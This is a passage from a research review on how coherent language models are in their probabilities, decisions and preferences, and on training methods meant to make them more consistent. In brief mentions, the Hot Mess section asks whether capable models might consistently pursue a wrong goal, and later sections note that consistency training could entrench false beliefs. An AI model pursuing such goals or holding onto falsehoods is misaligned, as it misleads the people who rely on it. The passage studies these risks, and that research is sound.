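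The predictions were scored by concordance, which measures how often they correctly order two patients for whom the model gave different answers to a question. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Inferring two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions.

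Smolin and Wilder could still predict the most capable models' answers accurately after leaving one of the three ways of presenting a decision, or a whole domain, out of the fitting. A single stated probability was also over 90 percent as useful for predicting the best models' other answers as all the remaining answers together. This is a much better result than in the betting experiment by Pal and colleagues, where models often bet against their own stated probabilities. But those models were older and had also seen a market price, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from capability.

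High concordance doesn't rule out systematic contradictions. A model that acted only at twice the instructed probability would still rank the patients correctly. Smolin and Wilder therefore also estimated the value of z at which each model switched from not acting to acting. The strongest of the three models they show, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed values. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. Reasonable caution about betting could explain some of this gap, but the gap largely disappeared in the strongest models.

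All 16 questions about a case also concern the same unknown, such as whether one patient has kidney disease. The experiment therefore shows that capable models are coherent on one narrow topic, even across separate conversations, but it doesn't test whether their beliefs about different topics fit together.

Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so there is no comparison with direct answers. A second experiment shows that written reasoning can create disagreement. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate lines of reasoning about a case and gave five probability estimates after each one. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. A model's decisions were also generally easier to predict from answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning. The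 same model, given the same facts about a patient in two conversations, can therefore reason differently in each, reach different beliefs, and act on them.

### Rewording across six sizes

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare model sizes more cleanly in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested six Qwen3 models with and without their long written reasoning. They had another model paraphrase questions from two factual sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH-500. They discarded paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning.

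They had the models always choose the most probable token, to remove random variation. They then marked each answer as correct, incorrect or, for the factual questions, not attempted. A mismatch means that the original question received a different mark from most of its paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of mismatches without long reasoning, then with it.

| Qwen3 size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
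|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 |
| 1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
| 4B | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
| 8B | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 |
| 14B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 |
| 32B | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 |

On TruthfulQA and the mathematics problems, larger models generally have fewer mismatches, at least up to 14 billion weights, and reasoning reduces mismatches at every size. Both trends hold fairly well in the average over all four sets, and Faghih and colleagues conclude that size and reasoning both improve consistency.

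SimpleQA is the exception, because reasoning increased mismatches there in four of the six models, including the three largest. Without reasoning, the smallest model looks very consistent, but only because it declined to answer 90 percent of the questions and got the rest wrong.

The exception suggests that much of the improvement on the other sets comes from accuracy. If a model answers each wording of a yes-or-no question independently and is correct 70 percent of the time, two of its answers will disagree 42 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy, they will disagree only 9.5 percent of the time, even if nothing else about the model has changed. The largest Qwen3 model solved about 94 percent of the original GSM8K problems without long reasoning but answered only 4 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so accuracy could hardly have made its SimpleQA answers consistent.

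Comparing marks also misses some disagreements, because two different wrong answers both count as incorrect. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers. Without long reasoning, the smallest model gave different numbers for two randomly chosen wordings of a problem 42 percent of the time, but the marks differed only 23 percent of the time. For the largest model, the figures were 11 and 9 percent. Consistency therefore improves more with model size than a comparison of marks shows.

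Some of the remaining mismatches may come from bad paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that a second model also accepted, mismatches fell from 4.1 percent to just under 3 percent in the largest model but rose slightly in the smallest, so the gap between the sizes did not come from bad paraphrases. The effect of reasoning is less certain because the questions scored with and without it are not exactly the same. On TruthfulQA, for example, the largest model has 388 scored questions without reasoning and 275 with it.

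### Variation as a share of error

A finding that seems to contradict these comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who wanted to know how very capable models will fail. A model might make the same mistake every time, as it would if it consistently pursued the wrong goal, or it might fail in a different way on each attempt. They split a model's error into two parts:

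error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues asked Qwen3 models 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 30 times each, with written reasoning switched on. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. The share of error due to variance fell with size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though they describe the rise as noisy.

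The share of a model's error due to variance can rise even when its answers vary less. Suppose its error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and its variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The variance has halved, but its share of the error has doubled from 25 to 50 percent because bias² has fallen faster, from 0.30 to 0.05.

Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to produce these numbers. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If a model gets a question right with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of squared bias, (1 − p)², and variance, p(1 − p). The share of error due to variance on any one question is therefore p. The table averages variance and error over the ten questions, then divides average variance by average error.

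| Model | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Error | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Larger, with no firm mistakes | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Larger, with two firm mistakes | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |

The second model gives varying answers to two questions, compared with four for the first, but it counts as more incoherent. The third counts as perfectly coherent even though it makes twice as many errors as the second.

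This arithmetic may also explain why easy and hard questions differ. On easy questions, a larger model may consistently get right the ones that a smaller model got right only sometimes, so the mistakes that remain are mostly consistent ones. On hard questions, it may sometimes get right what the smaller model always got wrong, which turns bias into variance. The main MMLU measure uses logarithms instead of squares, so the share there isn't exactly p, but Hägele and colleagues found similar results with squared error.

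The share is still useful for their original question because it indicates whether a model that has just made a mistake would probably make the same one again. It doesn't indicate how often the model contradicts itself, which depends on the size of the variance.

Hägele and colleagues also found that the share due to variance was higher when models reasoned for longer. Models reason for longer on harder questions, but the pattern also held among attempts at the same question. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they split each question's attempts into halves with shorter and longer reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the share due to variance was substantially higher in the longer one.

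This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where it is already unsure. When Hägele and colleagues allowed more reasoning, accuracy improved and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Allowing a model to reason may therefore help, even though unusually long reasoning is associated with more variation. Potash's comparison of wordings, however, found no sign that a model was more coherent when it reasoned for longer.

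With OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging the probabilities from E attempts divided the variance by about E, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. Averaging can't correct a mistake that the model repeats across attempts, or remove a contradiction between two answers that stay the same each time.

### Preferences that should stay in order

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models have more coherent preferences. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a fixed list and found that the choices fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. The choices were also largely transitive, so a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C.

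Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They tested whether the preferences carry over to new outcomes. They made 100 "ladders" from outcomes on the earlier list, each with seven versions ordered from worst to best. A ladder might describe recessions of decreasing depth. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair.

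If a model prefers a moderate recession to some other event, it should also prefer a mild recession to that event. Its rate of choosing the ladder's version should therefore never fall from one step to the next. A sequence of seven rates passes only if none of its six steps is a reversal, meaning a fall in the rate. The table gives the share of sequences that passed for three GPT-5.4 models from OpenAI, and how often each step would have to reverse to produce that share if steps reversed independently. For example, if each step has a 5 percent chance of reversing, about 74 percent of sequences pass (0.95⁶).

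| Model | In order, reasoning off | Implied reversals per step | In order, reasoning on | Implied reversals per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 20% | 58.2% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 10% | 74.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 14% | 58.6% | 9% |

Reasoning adds 17 to 33 points. The middle-sized model scores higher than the largest both with and without reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning scores higher than the largest without it. The strict test exaggerates these differences, since the 13-point gap between Mini and the full model without reasoning could come from about four more reversals per hundred steps.

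The models nearly always ranked two versions correctly when they saw them side by side. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose the better one 99 percent of the time. The reversals appeared when it compared each version with something else in a separate conversation. Its judgments were locally coherent but not globally coherent, and a test that only compared the versions directly would have missed the incoherence.

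However, a high score doesn't always show well-ordered preferences. A model that rejected all seven versions every time would also pass, because its rate would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 percent, but its choices hardly changed from one version to the next, and only 58 percent of its sequences showed a statistically clear trend. Making the same choice throughout is sometimes right, since even a mild recession may be worse than the alternative. Reasoning made clear trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of its benefit may come from more uniform choices rather than better-ordered ones.

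Reasoning also helped much less in other model families. It added 4 points for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

Orderly preferences were rarer on disputed subjects. On average across the models with reasoning, 39 percent of sequences about personal freedom and 43 percent of those about religion passed, compared with 89 percent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, as Andreas's account of simulated authors would predict. This evidence is weak because it comes from only three ladders about personal freedom, one about religion and four about life and species.

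These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because neighbouring versions on a ladder are much harder to keep in order than very different outcomes. Suppose a model's judgment of each outcome has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The model will reverse two outcomes about once in 5,000 comparisons if their true scores are 5 apart, but 24 percent of the time if they are 1 apart. A larger model could therefore keep distant outcomes in better order and still often reverse close ones.

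Comparing three models from one family is also a poor test of the effect of size. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this training may make preferences more orderly. They have not tested this, but if they are right, Mini scored better because of its training rather than its size.

### Steady answers that contradict each other

How much a model's answers vary is separate from whether they contradict each other. A model that always gave the three 90 percent answers about Ann, Bob and Cy would never vary, but its answers would still be contradictory. Hägele and colleagues measure how much answers vary, and Faghih and colleagues measure how answers change when a question is reworded. Neither result shows how often answers to different questions conflict.

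Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, compared such conflicts across model sizes. Like Li and colleagues, they took questions with exactly one right answer and asked separately whether each possible answer was correct, so the probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. The total was off by 0.25 on average for a model with 0.8 billion weights and by 0.04 for one with 27 billion. In earlier tests, Zhu and Griffiths also found that the larger model in each of two pairs was closer to coherent.

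Accuracy probably explains some of this too. A model that gives 0.99 to the right answer and 0.01 to each wrong one will have a total close to 1 just by being confident and right. Zhuang and colleagues also fine-tuned their models to give probabilities for decisions, and they trained the largest on a different mixture of examples, so ordinary chatbots may not show the same trend. They measured only direct answers. Salla and colleagues found that written reasoning barely raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent sets.

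The studies cover different kinds of agreement, and only two of them compare models both with and without written reasoning.

| What has to agree | Study | Models compared | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to one question | Hägele and colleagues | Qwen3 sizes | On |
| Answers to different wordings | Faghih and colleagues | Six Qwen3 sizes | Off and on |
| Probabilities and decisions about one case | Smolin and Wilder | Nine models of varying capability | On |
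| Choices between ordered outcomes | Ajayi and colleagues | Three GPT-5.4 models, and others | Off and on |
| Separate questions about rival answers | Zhuang and colleagues | Five sizes, 0.8 to 27 billion weights | Off |

None of the five papers tracks how coherence across domains changes as models grow. Smolin and Wilder come closest, since they could predict decisions in one domain from patterns they had fitted in the other two. This shows that a capable model turns beliefs into decisions in much the same way in all three domains, but not that its beliefs agree. A model could apply the same 20 percent threshold in medicine and finance and still assume that a drug works when advising a patient and that it doesn't when valuing the company that makes the drug.

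Testing whether larger models rely on the same belief for different tasks would require facts that matter in several subjects. Wolfram and Schein similarly checked whether gpt-4o repeated its mistakes about city populations in different tasks, but they studied only one model. The same test could be run on several sizes of one model family, with and without written reasoning.

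## Training models to be coherent

Larger models contradict themselves less partly because they get more answers right. Researchers have also tried to improve coherence directly, either by correcting a model's answers afterwards without changing the model, or by training it to give consistent answers. With training, the improvement can carry over to new conversations.

### Choosing a consistent set of answers

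Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, a program for repairing inconsistent answers like these. The earlier system, BeliefBank, needed people to collect the logical rules in advance. ConCoRD instead uses a second language model to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another.

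The program then scores combinations of answers. For each statement marked true in a combination, it multiplies the score by the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the first model gives that statement. For each relation the combination violates, it multiplies the score by 1 − r, where r is the second model's confidence in the relation.

Suppose Macaw assigns probabilities of 0.95 to "a sparrow is a bird", 0.9 to "birds have feet" and 0.4 to "a sparrow has feet". The odds are 19, 9 and 2/3. Suppose also that the second model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the first statement implying the third, and 0.8 to the second implying the third.

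| A sparrow is a bird | Birds have feet | A sparrow has feet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 19 × 9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 3.4 |
| yes | yes | yes | 19 × 9 × 2/3 = 114 |
| yes | no | no | 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 |
| no | yes | no | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 |

The other four combinations score at most 12.7, so ConCoRD changes the third answer to yes. The two confident answers override the doubtful one.

Any two of Macaw's three original answers are logically compatible, as are any two of Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway. ConCoRD compares answers in pairs, so it detects this conflict only if the second model has already learned something about birds. It would miss the conflict among the three claims about Ann, Bob and Cy, because no two of them conflict and no background knowledge helps.

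On BeliefBank's questions, the smaller of two Macaw models satisfied 83.5 percent of the applicable rules without ConCoRD and 92.0 percent with it. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure suited to questions whose answer is usually no, rose from 0.83 to 0.91. When Mitchell and colleagues supplied the correct rules instead of estimated ones, the model's answers were more consistent, satisfying 93.4 percent of the rules, but less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.86.

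Like the solver that repairs linked answers, ConCoRD doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still gives its original answer to any question outside the group that ConCoRD has checked.

### Training on the consequences

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, put the corrected answers into the weights. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from it. Their method approximates this in four steps:

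1. Start with a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that the seed implies and others that it contradicts.
3. Ask the model how probable each statement is, and find the most probable way of labelling them all true or false without breaking those relations.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, it can also learn to label the rejected statements false.

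Suppose the model generates the seed "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and assigns it a probability of 0.6. It assigns 0.2 to the implication "Australia's parliament meets in Sydney" and 0.7 to the contradictory statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradictory statement false, for a score of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the implication can be false and the contradictory statement true, which are the more probable values, for a score of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224. The second score is higher, so the method rejects the seed even though the model assigned it a probability above 0.5. If the seed came from a trusted source, the method would keep it and discard whatever conflicted with it.

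Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. For each task, the table uses the comparison method that performed best. For the edited facts, it also uses the best version of their own method.

| Task | Comparison | Deductive Closure Training |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts, with seeds from the model | 71.7% | 83.5% |
| Checking facts, with seeds from 20 labelled claims | 77.2% | 80.6% |
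| Questions that follow from 10 edited facts | 15.3% | 41.7% |
| Questions that follow from 1,000 edited facts | 11.4% | 15.4% |
| Naming the child after learning the parent | 7.1% | 48.3% |
| Giving the description after learning "description is name" | 3.0% | 15.7% |
| Giving the name after learning "name is description" | 27.0% | 10.7% |

Akyürek and colleagues summarise the gains with trusted seeds as 3 to 26 percent. The largest gain on edited facts, 26 points, comes from a test with only 30 questions per run, and it shrinks to 4 points with 1,000 edits. For reversals, Deductive Closure Training works by generating some of the reversed sentences and training the model on them. It may have missed so many reversals because its prompt asked for implications in general. They point out that a prompt designed for reversals could easily have produced all the test answers. The comparison method,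 which trains the model to answer as if the new fact were in its prompt, did better in the last row, but the model then recalled the facts in their original order only 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent with Deductive Closure Training.

Another test of coherence used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. In one pair, the claims were that the actor Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model labeled both claims true in 34.4 percent of pairs with ordinary prompting and in 19.2 percent after training.

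Part of this drop came from the model calling more claims false. The accuracy figures imply that the share of pairs in which it called both claims false rose from 18.4 to 27.6 percent. Those answers don't contradict each other, since Zendaya could have grown up in France, but one of them is always wrong. The model still improved overall, because the share of pairs with two right answers rose from 36.8 to 49.6 percent. But the deductive step added little on this test, since fine-tuning on the seeds alone, without implications or contradictions, gave nearly the same results, with 20.4 percent both true and 47.6 percent both right.

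### Building rules into the loss

Another approach starts from known rules and penalises the model for breaking them. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) does this with a semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds. For the rule "if A, then B", with the two statements treated as independent, it is

−log(1 − a(1 − b)),

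where a and b are the model's probabilities for A and B. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.4, the rule holds with probability 0.43. Training can improve this by raising b or by lowering a. The rule alone doesn't show which one is wrong, so the method also needs some known facts.

Models trained this way were more accurate and more consistent than both the original Macaw and a version of ConCoRD. When only 5 to 10 percent of the facts were available, they also did better than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, which tended to call everything false because about 90 percent of the statements were false. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a later version of this consistency training that accepts any rule built from "and", "or", "not" and "if".

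Other work in 2025 also trained models on the consequences of what they were taught. ChainEdit uses rules to derive further facts from an edit and adds them to the edit. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from its training documents, then included those inferences in its fine-tuning data.

### Training in the settled answer

*From Drift to Coherence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trains a model to agree with itself on a single question. When the model answers it repeatedly in one context, its probabilities drift for roughly five answers before they settle. The training tries to make the first answer match the later ones. It minimises

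−Σ p_late(a) log p_early(a),

summed over the possible answers a, where p_early and p_late are the average probabilities at an earlier and a later turn. The later probabilities serve as a fixed target. If the model starts at 60 percent for an answer and settles at 70, training pushes the starting value towards 70.

The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on questions from CommonsenseQA. Training sharply reduced drift on CommonsenseQA and two other sets of questions. Drift also fell without training when the researchers first added a few "seed answers" to the prompt. They got these answers by asking the model the question in the ordinary way. The table gives accuracy for the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B.

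| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Repeated answers, no seed answers | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seed answers | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |
| After training, five seed answers | 77.0% | 80.5% | 62.2% |

The second row is a reason not to treat the settled answer as what the model really believes. Without seed answers, the model's repeated answers were much less accurate than those it gave when asked once. The instruction to keep answering may itself have altered them. With five seed answers, the trained model was about as accurate as when asked once, and its confidence matched its accuracy better on all three sets. With one seed answer, that match was worse than when asked once on two of the three sets.

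This training targets only consistency among a model's answers to the same question. A model could assign 90 percent to each of the three claims about Ann, Bob and Cy every time it is asked, and the loss would not penalize it.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The most ambitious proposal would make coherence part of a model's main training. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe the system's core, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Their main aim is safety, so they want a model that predicts what will happen without trying to influence it.

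The proposal begins with the training text, where many contradictions originate. From the two web pages that date a battle to 1641 and 1642, the Predictor would learn only that one author wrote "1641" and another wrote "1642", and both of those statements are true. The date would be a hypothesis that helps explain why the authors wrote what they did. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

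The Predictor could answer a question directly or through such hypotheses. By the law of total probability, a coherent model gets the same result either way. Bengio and colleagues require a loss J that is zero only when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and all the data. Inconsistent probabilities among the hypotheses would raise J. Coherent answers that fit the data badly would also raise J, though a test of consistency alone would not detect them.

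They state what J must achieve but give no formula for it. The exact posterior is generally intractable, so a working loss would have to approximate it. They leave the algorithm for labelling the text to later work, and expect that the Predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution in practice. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* acknowledges that the assumptions need testing. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

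The closest evidence comes from models without this training. Potash compared direct answers with indirect ones, reached through hypotheses, in seven such models, as the proposal would, and found lasting gaps in four. Closing such a gap helps only if the worse answer moves towards the better one. Across all cases, the indirect answer was closer to the truth 39 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the two answers were far apart, the indirect answer was closer in 64 percent of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 28 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Training Haiku to match its direct answers to its indirect ones would probably make it more coherent but less accurate.

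### Too many relations to check

A thousand statements form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and a contradiction may involve any number of statements, so no method can check every combination. Akyürek and colleagues check only how each seed relates to the statements written from it, and they stop after one layer of implications.

Checking more relations doesn't always help either. In one experiment, the model was given the test claims without their labels and wrote statements related to them. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 of these statements gave 84.5 percent accuracy. Adding implications and contradictions brought the total to nearly 29,000 statements, and accuracy fell to 80.3 percent. Many of the relations the model had written were evidently wrong. When it rechecked each one, it discarded half of the statements, and accuracy rose to 85.5 percent.

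The scoring rule has a related problem. Accepting a seed means accepting all its implications, while rejecting it doesn't constrain them. Implications that the model doubts therefore count against the seed, but those it believes don't count in its favour. Suppose a true seed has a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the model wrongly gives one implication a probability of 0.3, the odds fall to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7. A second such implication lowers them to about 0.7, and the method rejects the seed however many other implications the model believes. Mitchell and colleagues noticed the same tendency in ConCoRD. They gave extra credit when a belief and its consequence were both accepted, which consistently improved the results.

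### Coherent falsehoods

Joyce's theorem shows that for any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set is more accurate, but training may produce a different coherent set that is less accurate. For example, the three 90 percent answers about Ann, Bob and Cy have a squared error of 0.83 if one person differs from the other two. Answering 0 to all three is coherent, since everyone could be home, but its squared error in the same case is 2.

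*From Drift to Coherence* acknowledges that its training stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to teach a model consistent false facts. Slocum and colleagues have since used documents about imaginary worlds to teach models false facts, and the models usually held on to the plausible ones when challenged.

These methods are safer when some of the statements come from outside the model. In the fact-checking experiments, the best result with the model's own seeds was 83.7 percent, and adding 20 trusted claims raised it only to 84.9 percent. This is a weak test of how much outside facts could help, because there were so few claims.

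### Learning from its own mistakes

A model that writes its own training text may become more confident in its errors. In the example about Australia, the method rejected the false seed because the model's other beliefs were more accurate. Suppose the model instead assigns a probability of 0.8 to parliament meeting in Sydney and 0.3 to Canberra being the capital. Accepting the seed scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336, while rejecting it still scores 0.224. The model would then train on two false statements that support each other.

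Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method, without the consistency check, improves accuracy under certain conditions. If the seed is correct with probability s, a correct seed must multiply the model's chance of answering a related question correctly by more than 1/s. Suppose seeds are correct 80 percent of the time and the model would otherwise answer the related question correctly 40 percent of the time. A correct seed must then raise that 40 percent to more than 50 percent. At exactly 50 percent, accuracy after training could still be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if every wrong seed led to a wrong answer. If seeds were correct only half the time, a correct seed would have to raise the model's chance from 40 percent to more than 80 percent.

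The 12-point gain from the model's own seeds suggests that the model corrected more errors than it reinforced. The gain was about half as large without the consistency check, though results varied enough between runs that this difference is uncertain. A model can also become more firmly wrong on some subjects even when its average score rises, and Akyürek and colleagues say their tests may have missed such cases. Their experiments don't show what would happen if a model repeated the process many times, with each round starting from the previous round's errors.

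### Kinds of relation outside the training

If a model could learn to be coherent in general from a sample of relations, nobody would need to check every relation. The evidence so far shows only narrower transfer. Models trained with semantic loss became more consistent about things that did not appear in their training and about consequences they had not seen, but the logical rules they had to follow were of the same kind as in training. Training on settled answers also improved consistency on new subjects, but the tests measured only whether a model answered one question consistently.

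The model answered questions about reversals better after Deductive Closure Training than after ordinary fine-tuning, and the method used the same general prompt as it did for fact-checking. The model had trained on implications of the same facts it was tested on, so the improvement isn't transfer to a new kind of relation. Chaudhry and colleagues looked for wider effects and found that writing out the consequences of one set of facts did not measurably help with a second set.

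Scientist AI depends on this kind of transfer. Most of its training text would record what people said, but the Predictor would have to apply what it learned to questions about what is true, including in fields with few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect the structure of language to make this possible but list it as an assumption to test.

None of these methods has yet improved a model's coherence on a kind of relation that was absent from its training. Results from Luo and colleagues' guessing game give some reason to doubt that they will. Training a model to keep its secret choice steady did little to help it avoid open contradictions, and the reverse was also true.
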